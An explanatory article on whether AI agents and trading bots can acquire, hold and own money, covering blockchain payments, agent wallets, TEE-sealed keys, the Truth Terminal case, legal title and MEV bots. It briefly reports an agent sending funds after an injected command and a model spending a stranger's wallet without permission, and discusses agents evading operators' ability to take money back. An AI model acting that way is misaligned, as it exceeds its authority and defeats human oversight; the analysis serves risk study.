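# What autonomous trading bots show about AI agents acquiring and holding resources

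## Trading bots, AI agents and money held by software

A trading bot is a computer program that places trades by fixed or learned rules, without a person approving each one. Firms have run trading bots on stock and currency markets for decades. Since the late 2010s people have also run them on blockchains, where a program can move money without a bank. AI agents are newer. An AI agent is a system built around a language model that plans and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, towards a goal that someone has stated in ordinary language. In 2025 and 2026 companies began to give AI agents money to spend. The operator, meaning the person or firm that runs a bot or an agent, can normally change it, stop it and take its money. Whether operators could still do this with capable agents that have their own funds is an open question, and the record of trading bots is some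 of the best evidence on it.

### Exchanges and automated trading

An exchange is a market where buyers and sellers of an asset meet under common rules. Most exchanges keep an order book, a running list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $99.98 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.02. A trader who wants to buy immediately pays $100.02. A more patient trader can offer $99.99 and wait for a seller. The exchange matches orders by price and, where prices are equal, usually by time of arrival, so traders can profit from being faster. Firms called market makers offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the four-cent gap, but they risk the price moving before they can cancel their offers.

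Computers were first used in share trading to carry orders. From 1976 brokers could send small orders to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange electronically. By the 1990s brokers had programs that split a client's large order into many small ones and sent them to the market through the day, to avoid pushing the price against the client, but a person still chose what to buy. Then trading moved from floors to servers, and in 2001 US share prices went from fractions of a dollar to steps of one cent. Both changes favoured firms that could post and cancel offers within milliseconds. By about 2010 these high-frequency traders, which deal with their own money and often hold a position for seconds, took part in roughly half of all US share trading. Nobody at such a firm approves individual trades. The staff write and test the strategy, set limits on positions and losses, and monitor trading,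 while brokers and exchanges can cut the connection.

### A payment on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no single administrator. Money on it sits at an address, and whoever has the matching private key, a secret number, can move it. If a program owes a supplier 50 dollars' worth of a token, its wallet, the software that keeps the key, writes a transaction with the recipient, the amount, a serial number that prevents anyone from replaying the payment, and a fee. The wallet then computes a signature from the key and the transaction. Anyone can check the signature, but only a holder of the key can produce it. The procedure is the same whether a person or a program signs. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls the key a bearer asset for this reason. Whoever holds the key controls the money, whereas an administrator can revoke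 a password to a web service.

The signed transaction goes out to the network and waits in the mempool, a public holding area for payments that are not yet in the ledger. Bots read the mempool, and some profit by getting their own trades in just before or after someone else's. This kind of income is called maximal extractable value (MEV). One of the network's computers picks waiting transactions, generally preferring those with higher fees, puts them in order and publishes them as a block. The other computers check the signatures and balances and add the block to their copies of the ledger. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) explains that the payment can still be reversed for a short while, because the network may drop its most recent blocks in favour of a competing version.

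Once a blockchain transaction is final, no bank or court can reverse it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

Many blockchains also store programs called smart contracts, which can hold funds and run as written whenever someone calls them. In most cases, not even the author can change a smart contract once it is on the ledger. Stablecoins are tokens that aim to hold the value of a currency, and smart contracts keep track of them. Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT dominate dollar stablecoins, and each company keeps reserves against the tokens it issues. Stablecoins suit software that has bills to pay because their value does not swing as Bitcoin's does. But they also make their holders depend on the issuing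 company. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that Circle and Tether can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask.

A centralised crypto exchange such as Coinbase holds its customers' money, keeps an order book on its own servers and normally checks who its customers are. A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts that users trade with directly from a wallet, without opening an account. Many decentralised exchanges have no order book. They keep a pool of two tokens and set the price by formula. The simplest formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool contains 100 ether and 200,000 USDC, the product is 20 million and the price is about $2,000 per ether. Someone who takes out one ether must leave the pool with 20,000,000 ÷ 99 = 202,020 USDC, and so pays $2,020 before fees. Someone who takes out ten pays about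 $2,222 for each. Every trade shifts the price, and a bot that finds ether cheaper elsewhere can buy it there and sell it into the pool.

### How much a person still does

The simplest trading bot can only follow a fixed rule, such as buying on one exchange and selling on another when the price gap exceeds the fees. Its operator writes the rule, puts up the money and supplies the key or the account.

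The operator of a learning trader supplies a measure of success, such as profit over a day, and the program develops its own rule by trial and error. The results can surprise the people who built it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe simulations by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which separate learning traders came to collude, though no one had programmed them to. Random price movements sometimes made aggressive trading go badly for a program, which then stopped trading that way. Eventually all the programs traded cautiously, and all of them benefited. People still choose the market, the capital and the measure of success, and they can switch the program off, but they no longer write the strategy.

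A language-model agent with a wallet can pursue a goal in more ways than a trading bot can. Asked to increase a sum of money, it might trade, buy data, write software or publish a smart contract. Its authority depends on its design. Algithami's survey describes a range, from agents that only read the ledger, to agents that draft transactions for a person to sign or act within delegated limits, to agents that sign by themselves. Even when an agent signs by itself, someone has set its goal, funded its wallet and paid for its model and server. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places tool-using agents with a human sponsor at the lowest of four levels of independence, because the sponsor can end the agent by shutting down the process or withdrawing its credentials.

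Their next level begins when an agent controls its own funds and earns its keep. Over some period, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C

Here C is the total cost of running the model, outside tools, rented computers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. A self-funding agent of this kind doesn't need a sponsor to add money to its wallet, but a person still launched it, and whoever runs the computer it depends on can stop it however much money it has. Qu and colleagues reserve their two highest levels for agents that copy themselves faster than anyone removes them and also rewrite their own strategies. They present these as a near-term possibility but concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

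### Wallets and payment tools for agents

Coinbase supplies many of the tools that agents use to hold and spend money. Its AgentKit software lets an agent manage a wallet and send transactions. According to the developer documentation of Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, the wallet sits in Coinbase's infrastructure and the agent never has access to the private key. In February 2026 the company added a wallet product that any agent can use. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) presents it as a solution for agents "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point." A person still approves spending, but only once and in advance, when the developer sets a limit for each session and each transaction. Screening software blocks risky counterparties, and the keys stay in hardware that the model can't access.

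x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025, lets software pay for things on the web. It takes its name from an old and almost unused web status code, 402, "Payment Required". An agent asks a weather service for a forecast, and the server replies with the code and a price, perhaps one cent in USDC. The agent signs an authorisation and repeats its request. A go-between known as a facilitator checks the signature, posts the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee, and the forecast comes back. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with permission. Under AP2, as CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes it, signed "mandates" state what an agent may do and within what limits. Google handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, in April 2026.

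Of these tools, x402 has the clearest public record. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, cites figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis showing that Base had carried over 138 million x402 payments in total by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87% of them were for less than ten cents. Developers also started using new wallets sooner, with the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment falling from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

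The number of payments is a poor guide to how much agents buy, however, because facilitators cover the fees and anyone can pay themselves. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, and looked at who had funded each wallet and where the money ended up. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, with money going back to the payer or round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within clusters of linked wallets, which may be deliberate padding or a wallet company's internal bookkeeping. Independent trade was worth between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached a service the researchers could name, and $20.3 million, which is less than half of the total.

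Payment records also don't show whether the sender was an AI agent or a plain script, since both leave the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to distinguish them for the analytics firm TRM Labs. Hodge started with $52.7 million in x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments and other suspicious flows, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The test treats a wallet that keeps paying the same price as a script, so it may miss agents with a single narrow job.

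Recent monthly figures are also modest. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.6 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, made by 16,892 buyers and totalling $639,049. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a far larger sum because it counts every payment on five blockchains that used the same kind of signed authorisation, and 88% of that money passed through one contract that moves stablecoins between chains. A rival system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo settled about $25,000 in its first weeks in spring 2026, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Agents can spend money without approval for each payment, but so far they spend little, and nearly all of it is money provided by a developer.

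### The case for concern

AI safety researchers pay attention to money because an agent could use it to buy services, hire people for work that software cannot do, and buy computing power to run more copies of itself. Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, the field's term for an ability that suggests a capacity for great harm. Tests of whether a model could replicate itself have therefore included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. An agent could seek money without being designed to, because more resources help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

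Put as an argument, the worry runs as follows:

1. Trading bots already gain and hold money without a person's approval of each act.
2. AI agents are getting the same access to money, together with wider abilities.
3. What has kept bots in check will not keep agents in check.
4. So AI agents may build up resources beyond human control.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the checks on trading bots will fail for AI agents. Bots have stayed within bounds partly because they are narrow. An arbitrage program that makes a fortune cannot use it to rent a server, though a general agent might. Rivals also compete profits away, operators watch their own money closely, and exchanges, stablecoin issuers and identity rules restrict most of what money on a blockchain can buy. Marino and Juels think an agent could learn to avoid the exchanges and issuers by using services with lax rules. Coinbase's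 wallets suggest otherwise, because an agent using one spends through a company that keeps the keys and enforces the limits.

The word "hold" in the first premise also needs care. High-frequency programs and blockchain bots both move large sums unattended, but a person can still take the money back. A high-frequency program trades its firm's money in the firm's account, and a blockchain bot's operator usually has a copy of the key the bot uses to sign transactions.

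## Holding, controlling and owning money

People who write that a bot "has" money may mean any of four things, and in an ordinary company four different parties would answer to them. The treasurer can sign a payment. The directors can remove the treasurer and move the money to another account. The company is the legal owner, and the shareholders get the profit. Money that software handles raises the same four questions:

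- Who can sign, that is, produce a payment that the bank or blockchain will accept?
- Who can take the money back, by moving it, freezing it or replacing the software?
- Who has legal title, the claim to the money that a court would enforce?
- Who enjoys the gain?

The operator of an ordinary trading bot usually has a copy of the bot's key, and so can sign payments or empty the wallet at any time. The money and profit usually also legally belong to the operator, or to clients who put up the money.

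Even here, an outsider may be able to spend the money without having the key. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, an agent with a wallet of ether, which sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had inserted a command into its input. The agent produced a valid signature, and the blockchain processed the payment like any other.

A treasury run by token holders works without a private key. Many blockchain projects keep their funds in a smart contract and give voting rights to whoever holds the project's token, an arrangement called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A holder proposes a payment, the others vote in proportion to their tokens, and if enough of them approve, the contract sends the money. A single holder can control the treasury only by having enough tokens to win a vote. The holders can redirect money while it is in the contract, but recovering it after it leaves is very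 hard. In 2016, an attacker drained an early fund called The DAO. Ethereum's developers and users recovered the money only by changing the rules of the whole network, and some of them refused to accept the change.

Legal ownership of such a treasury is often unclear. Some projects set up a company or foundation to own the assets. Without one, a court has to decide what legal relationship the token holders have with each other. In 2022 a federal court in California let a US regulator sue one such group, Ooki DAO, as an unincorporated association.

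### Truth Terminal

The press called the chatbot Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. The researcher Andy Ayrey created it by training a model on his conversations with another chatbot, and he gave it an account on the social network X in July 2024. Its money came from other people. According to Pirate Wires' *the first ai meme god*, the investor Marc Andreessen was negotiating with the bot within a week, and offered it $50,000 in bitcoin after it said it needed a processor, further training and "financial security". In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) describe the $50,000 as a grant, and say that an anonymous developer created GOAT, the token associated with the bot and named after a crude joke in its posts.

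Truth Terminal promoted GOAT, and the token's total market value rose to $1.3 billion. Fans and scammers then sent the bot other tokens, hoping for a mention. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes one case in which people found a chat log containing a plan for a new token and a request for a share of it. They issued the token and sent that share to the bot's wallet, where it was briefly worth more than $7 million. The bot's posts helped make these gifts valuable, but it did not earn the money by trading.

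Ayrey could sign for the wallet. In an October 2024 post, reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he wrote that he managed it, that he would transfer it to a trust or similar body, and that the holdings would stay as they were until there was a transparent way of governing them. Others had also given him 1.25 million GOAT of his own. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* valued these at $490,000 and reported that he said he had not traded any. Ayrey maintained that the bot wrote all its posts itself, and Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* adds that he approved them before they went out. If so, he controlled which posts were published as well as the wallet.

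On 27 November 2024 Ayrey announced that all the funds were moving to a "globally distributed" multisig, a wallet that pays out only when several key holders sign. He said he would not buy or sell until he had published a statement on governance. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*, which reported the announcement, doesn't name any of the key holders. The move meant Ayrey no longer had to guard the money alone, but it gave the bot no more power over it.

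The legal body, a foundation, followed in January 2025. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) says that it would manage the bot's intellectual property and the assets in its wallet. Ayrey described this as a temporary step toward making the bot autonomous. A financial committee discussed with him what to do with the assets, and the project completed a private trade in Fartcoin, another token that the bot's posts had inspired. CryptoRank, a crypto data site, reports that lawyers also looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on their paper value. This suggests that the bot did not already legally own the tokens.

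Pirate Wires reported that by March 2025 the foundation could enter into contracts for the bot through human custodians. Ayrey had installed a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto promoters. The bot had repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money, but only the people with the keys could have transferred it. Ayrey hoped the bot would one day become an investor and sit on his board.

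### A key that no person has seen

Truth Terminal's keys were in human hands throughout. A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes another arrangement possible. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter, and Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions of it. An agent can make its own key there and use it without showing it to anyone. A typical set-up works like this:

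1. The deployer loads the agent's program into the TEE. The processor encrypts the memory that the program uses and computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program generates a random number inside the TEE and uses it as the private key. It calculates the matching blockchain address and publishes the address alone.
3. The processor signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the code's hash and the address. An outsider can trace the signature to a certificate from the chip maker, then build the program from its published source and check that the hashes match.
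4. To make a payment, the program writes and signs a transaction inside the TEE. It hands the result to the host computer, which forwards it to the blockchain.
5. A restart would wipe the key from memory, so the program also saves an encrypted copy to disk. The processor derives the encryption key from a secret in the chip and from the identity of the program, so that another machine or another program cannot open the copy.

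Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, writes that such an attestation proves that the code matches the expected hash, that the TEE is genuine, and that secrets such as private keys were not exposed. The third claim is less direct, because it follows only if the published program contains no instruction or bug that exposes the key, and if the chip resists attack.

Outsiders therefore still have to trust the chip maker's certificate, which authenticates the whole arrangement, and its design, which has to keep the key from leaking. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's TEEs by monitoring the traffic between processor and memory. Whoever operates the host computer has that access. The operator can also cut the power or the network connection without breaking any encryption. If the operator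 also deletes the only saved copy of the key, the money stays on the blockchain and nobody can ever spend it.

The power to update the code matters even more, because whoever approves a new version could approve one that sends out the entire balance. If only the exact original program can open the saved key, its bugs are permanent. Developers may therefore tie the key to their own signature, so that any later version they sign can open it, or let a separate service release the key to versions it approves. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes TEEs as letting an agent seal its keys so that nobody, including the deployer, can extract them or sign in the agent's place, but this is true only if nobody has kept the power to update the program.

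The agent's decisions may also come from outside the TEE. If the sealed program queries a language model on another company's servers and acts on the answers, that company can influence what the program signs.

An experiment by Keisuke Suzuki shows that cryptography can verify which network is acting without settling who controls it. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent around a small neural network and calculated all 416 of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from the agent's private key. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain. Before accepting each step, the blockchain checked a proof that the weights still belonged to the key, and it rejected a network with substituted weights. But the proof did not establish who else could access the key. Suzuki treats safekeeping of the key as an outside assumption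 and concedes that an operator who hosts the agent on a single machine can halt or seize it.

### When the operator dies

If a bot's operator dies, the bot can also end up with a key that no living person has. In what they call speculative design, Hu and Fangting imagine a family with a death certificate, a will and a court order, while the dead man's agent goes on trading from a wallet that nobody can open. The same would happen if an operator lost their only copy of the key, or if a DAO collapsed after its members stopped voting. Hu and Fangting also draft a fictional technical standard that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir.

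Under inheritance law, title to the money passes to the heirs whether or not they can find the private key, so they own it even if only the agent can move it. This conflicts with the scenario's premise that "ownership means holding a private key, and nothing more".

Whether the heirs can recover the money depends on where the key is and what the wallet holds. If the key is on an ordinary rented server, the hosting company may be able to give them access. If a company keeps the keys, as in Coinbase's product for agents, the heirs can take their court order there. For stablecoins, they can apply to the issuer, which can freeze or confiscate a balance. They have none of these remedies for ether at an address whose only key is in a TEE.

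Many bots would stop soon after their operator died, because the credit card that pays for the server would stop working. Hu and Fangting describe an agent that instead pays its bills from its own wallet. If the wallet runs out of money, the agent freezes, but anyone can restart it later by sending it money.

The table gives the answers for the five cases.

| Case | Who can sign | Who can take the money back | Who has legal title | Who enjoys the gain |
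|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bot | The bot and its operator | The operator | The operator or its clients | The operator or its clients |
| Treasury governed by token holders | The contract pays after a successful vote | The token holders, until the money leaves the contract | Often unclear, unless a company or foundation owns it | The token holders |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, then several key holders | The same people | Ayrey or the foundation, but not the bot | The bot's project, and people who held GOAT as it rose |
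| Agent with its key sealed in a TEE | The program in the TEE | Whoever can update the program, if anyone can | Most likely the deployer | Whoever the program pays, usually the deployer |
| Agent whose operator died and left no key | The agent | For stablecoins, the issuer; otherwise perhaps nobody | The heirs | Nobody, until the heirs gain access |

### Could software own money?

The software does not have title in any of the five cases. The law gives title only to human beings and to bodies, such as companies, that a statute treats as persons, and a program is neither. A program can no more own money than a dog can own the money someone sets aside for its care. Xu points out that an agent without a legal sponsor cannot open a bank account or enter into a binding agreement, and that an agent inside a shell company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. Xu also says that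 today's agents cannot hold or transfer value. Xu is right about title, but a program with a private key can hold and transfer value, and Xu's own proposal for an economy of agents relies on its doing so.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law already allows something close to ownership by software. His argument relies on the limited liability company, whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a private contract, the operating agreement. A person founds a company as its only member and writes into the operating agreement that the company will act as a certain program directs. The founder transfers the program and some money to the company and then resigns. If Bayern is right, the company then has no members but still owns the money, can sue and make contracts, and must follow the program's decisions.

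Company law is the obvious obstacle. Under the model act that many American states have drawn on, a company dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern replies that the act lists the rules an operating agreement may not change, and this one is not on the list, so the founder could override it in advance. Bayern also suggests a fallback in which two companies each become the other's only member, so neither is ever without one.

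Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, rejects this reading of the statutes. The most natural purpose of a grace period is to give a dead member's heirs time to find a successor, and a judge might well doubt that legislators meant to let a founder extend it indefinitely. The program's instructions may also be hard to enforce. The model act binds the company to its operating agreement, which supports Bayern's argument, but if a bank ignored the program, the company would need someone to go to court on its behalf. The company also has to file reports, pay taxes and keep an agent who can receive legal papers, and a state can dissolve it if it fails to.

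Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thinks such companies are possible and finds the prospect alarming. Fines and prison deter the people behind an ordinary company, but a company controlled only by software has nobody to imprison. LoPucki also doubts that states would quickly change their laws to address this, because they compete for company registrations.

Bayern, Scherer and LoPucki all argue from the text of statutes rather than from court rulings about companies run by software. Even on Bayern's reading, the company, not the program, would be the owner. This could help an agent, because the company could rent an office or sue a thief, which an agent with only a private key could not do. It could also hurt the agent, because the company would have a registered address and a court could order its bank to hand over its money.

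### Which of the four matters for safety

An agent can spend money it does not own, so a law against software owning property would not stop it from making payments. Ishtiaque (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract*, reports that an OpenAI model used a stranger's wallet on a test network, without permission, to pay the fees for a task. The tokens were only for testing, but a real blockchain would have accepted the signature too.

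A large balance can be quite safe, so headlines about rich bots are a poor guide to risk. Truth Terminal's wallet was worth millions of dollars on paper, but the bot could not move any of the tokens in it. An agent has more independence with a far smaller wallet if the key is held in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and no one can update the program.

For safety, the most important questions are who can sign transactions and, above all, who can take the money back. The power to sign determines what an agent can do before anyone notices, and a spending limit can reduce that. If a person can take the money back, they can keep a mistake from continuing. They need to be able to do this even when the agent tries to prevent it. Having a copy of the key may not be enough, because the agent could move the funds to a new address before the operator acts.

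Title and gain matter less directly. Title gives someone standing to ask a court, an exchange or a stablecoin issuer for help, and gives victims someone to sue. Gain affects whether anyone wants to intervene. A deployer who receives a sealed agent's profits every week has a good reason to keep its server running, even when other people want it to stop.

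## How blockchain bots make money and lose it

Bots on Ethereum, the most closely studied blockchain, earn money mainly from arbitrage, liquidations and sandwich attacks. Their operators, known as searchers, look for trades that will be profitable if they land in the right place in a block. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, trace the problem of transaction ordering to a Reddit post of August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, in which a user warned that whoever orders transactions could place their own trades before and after someone else's.

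In *Light into Darkness*, Luo, Li and colleagues examined 2,052 bots that traded on Ethereum in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,283 arbitrage bots, 605 sandwich bots and 291 liquidation bots, with some bots counted in more than one group. Together the bots sent 2.5 million transactions and made about $40 million in profit. Trades that each made over $1,000 brought in only 2.21% of that profit.

### Arbitrage and liquidation

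Arbitrage means buying something at a low price in one place and selling it at a higher price in another. For example, a pool might hold 1,000 ether (ETH) and 2,000,000 USDC, keep the product of the two amounts constant and, for simplicity, charge no fee. ETH initially costs 2,000 USDC. Someone who pays in 100,000 USDC receives 47.62 ETH, and the pool's price rises to about 2,205. If ETH still costs $2,000 elsewhere, a bot can buy 47.62 ETH there for $95,238 and sell it into the pool for 100,000 USDC. The bot gains $4,762, and the pool's price returns to 2,000. This is called back-running because the bot trades straight after someone else. The bot collects what the buyer lost by pushing up the price, but it did not worsen the buyer's price.

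A bot that trades only on one blockchain can put the purchase and the sale into a single transaction. The blockchain carries out both or neither, so a failed attempt usually costs no more than the transaction fee. A bot that trades between a pool and a centralised exchange such as Binance lacks this protection. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, assume that searchers, who run these bots, trade in the pool first, wait for confirmation and then make the opposite trade on the exchange. From price movements they infer that the two largest searchers made the exchange trade 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the block's scheduled time. If the price moves against a searcher between the two trades, the searcher bears the loss.

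Liquidation bots earn money by repaying other people's loans when the deposits backing them have lost too much value. Blockchain lending platforms usually require borrowers to deposit tokens worth more than the loan. Suppose a platform lends up to 80% of a deposit's value, and someone deposits 10 ETH at $2,000 each and borrows 15,000 USDC. If ETH falls to $1,800, the deposit is worth $18,000 and the loan is about 83% of that, which is over the limit. The platform's smart contract then lets anyone repay part of the loan and take some of the deposit at a discount. With a 5% bonus, a bot that repays 6,000 USDC receives 3.5 ETH, worth $6,300. Lenders rely on bots to do this before the deposit is worth less than the debt. Luo and colleagues counted only 11,268 liquidations, compared with 1.3 million arbitrage transactions and 1.2 million sandwich transactions.

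### A sandwich attack in numbers

In a sandwich attack, a bot finds a pending purchase in the mempool, buys the same token just before it and sells just after it. The victim's purchase raises the price at which the bot sells. The table shows one attack on the same pool, again without fees.

| Step | ETH in the pool | USDC in the pool | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | |
| The bot pays 50,000 USDC | 975.61 | 2,050,000 | 24.39 ETH |
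| The victim pays 100,000 USDC | 930.23 | 2,150,000 | 45.38 ETH |
| The bot sells 24.39 ETH | 954.62 | 2,095,068 | 54,932 USDC |

The bot gains 4,932 USDC, which is exactly what the victim overpaid. The victim paid 100,000 USDC for 45.38 ETH, which would have cost 95,068 USDC in the untouched pool. Without the bot, the same money would have bought 47.62 ETH, so the attack costs the victim 2.24 ETH, or almost 5% of the purchase. If the pool charged a typical fee of 0.3% on every trade, the bot would still gain about 4,600 USDC.

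Traders can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If the victim had allowed a shortfall of at most 1%, the purchase would have gone through only for 47.14 ETH or more. The bot could then have spent at most about 10,300 USDC on its first trade, and would have gained about 1,050. If it had spent more, the victim's purchase would have failed, leaving the bot with ETH and nobody to push up the price.

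Carelessly set limits can be very expensive. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a trader who tried to exchange 220,000 USDC for USDT in March 2025 and, after a sandwich attack, received only about 5,000 USDT.

### Trading with borrowed money

A flash loan lets a bot trade with capital it does not have. The bot borrows, trades and repays within a single transaction. If it cannot repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender does not need to take a deposit or know who the borrower is.

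In the arbitrage example, the bot needed $95,238 to buy ETH. If the cheap ETH were in another pool on the same blockchain, the bot could borrow 95,238 USDC, buy the ETH, sell it for 100,000 USDC, repay the loan with a small charge and keep the rest. If someone else closed the price gap first, the sale would not cover the debt, and the whole transaction, including the loan, would be cancelled. The operator would lose only the transaction fee.

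Luo and colleagues found that 902 of the 2,052 bots they studied used flash loans, and that transactions using them brought in 56.1% of all profit. Flash loans only work for trades that begin and end in one transaction. They cannot fund the first half of an ordinary sandwich, because the victim's transaction comes between the bot's purchase and its sale. They also cannot fund the Binance side of an arbitrage or pay for servers. Because anyone can take out a flash loan, using one gives a searcher no capital advantage over rivals who have found the same trade.

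### How bidding passes the money on

Bots that find the same trade compete for a place in the block. They used to bid publicly by raising their transaction fees. Mancino and Sevim describe how failed bids filled blocks and made ordinary payments more expensive. Most of this competition has since moved to private auctions.

Every 12 seconds Ethereum selects a validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, to publish the next block. Most validators leave the work of filling the block to specialist firms called builders, using software named MEV-Boost. The money passes through several hands:

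1. A searcher sends a builder a bundle of transactions in a fixed order, with a payment for including it.
2. The builder combines bundles and ordinary transactions into a block and offers the validator a price for publishing it.
3. A go-between called a relay holds the block and shows the validator only the price and a header, a short summary that does not reveal the trades.
4. The validator signs the header with the highest price, and the relay then releases the full block.

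The relay keeps the contents back because a validator who could read them might copy the searchers' trades.

Suppose two searchers find the sandwich worth 4,932 USDC, and one is willing to pay 4,500 for its place. The other has to offer more than that to win, which leaves it less than 432. A searcher who is the only one to find a trade can keep nearly all the profit. In *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, Sarenche and Liu (2026) use a model to show that this winner-take-all auction rewards whoever ranks first, even if the runner-up's code is almost as good. A small but lasting advantage can therefore win one searcher most of the income. They propose sharing rewards among several good submissions, which is difficult because a searcher could submit copies of the same code under different names.

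Luo and colleagues found that validators received 75.4% of the profit and builders 6.4%. The bots' own contracts kept 11.7%, and 5.1% went to the addresses that sent the transactions, which usually belong to the operators. On these figures, the searchers, who found the trades, wrote the code and took the risk, received about a sixth of the profit.

### Who keeps the profit

The largest searchers make their money from arbitrage between pools and centralised exchanges. Wu and colleagues identified 7.2 million such trades on Ethereum between August 2023 and March 2025, with a total volume of $241.7 billion. They estimate that 19 searchers took $233.8 million from these trades. Three of them (Wintermute, SCP and one that Wu and colleagues call Kayle) took 73% of that amount, and by early 2025 their share was around 90%. Only 12 of the 19 searchers were still active in October 2024.

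| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million |
| Kayle | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million |
| Shen (also a label) | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | $11.8 million |
| All 19 | $233.8 million | $143.7 million | $90.1 million |

The searchers kept less than four cents for every $100 they traded, and SCP's median profit per trade was 86 cents. Even these figures are probably too high for the trades the researchers found, because their method ignores how a searcher's own sale moves the price on the exchange. One searcher, labelled Graves, paid builders about twice what it earned.

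Other counts show a few searchers far ahead of the rest. Sarenche and Liu cite earlier research in which 11 searchers accounted for more than 80% of the volume of this kind of arbitrage, and the top two for 49.2%. Activity was similarly uneven among the arbitrage contracts that Luo and colleagues studied, where the median contract sent 13 transactions, the average was 675, and the busiest sent 36,945. One owner may have several contracts, so control of this business could be even more concentrated.

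Sandwich attacks pay badly on Ethereum's secondary networks, which process transactions more cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. Gogol and colleagues examined five of them, including Base, from January to September 2025. These networks have no public mempool, so a bot has to guess when a victim's trade will arrive. The researchers estimate that a bot would get its two trades on either side of the victim's only 5% to 20% of the time. Among trades that fit the sandwich pattern, the median case on each network lost between $0.44 and $2.23 after costs.

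About 95% of the cases did not fit the economics of a real sandwich attack, and most were probably ordinary arbitrage or unrelated trades that happened to fall in the same order. They therefore do not show that thousands of bots tried such attacks and failed. The results are better evidence that sandwich attacks are rare on these networks than that bots in general lose money there.

### The rise and fall of jaredfromsubway.eth

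The best-known sandwich bot on Ethereum is jaredfromsubway.eth, whose operator is anonymous. In *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, the security company Blockaid estimates that the bot accounts for 70% of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum, but gives no period or method. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, give a narrower but better documented figure. They found that in late 2024, an address linked to the bot made about 65% of the sandwich attacks on trades that people had sent privately.

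The bot that Luo and colleagues call the highest-earning of its time spent 92.9% of its revenue on transaction fees. Its operator paid these fees to get a high success rate and relied on volume for profit. The bot traded an unusually wide range of tokens, 7,097 in total, and at one point held 824 at once, while the second-ranked bot never held more than 103. In August 2024 its profits collapsed within a week, and the operator abandoned it and started a successor that used a more complicated form of its attack.

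By 2026 the successor had plenty of money to trade with. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that in May the bot committed over $1.14 million to sandwich a trade worth a few dollars by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

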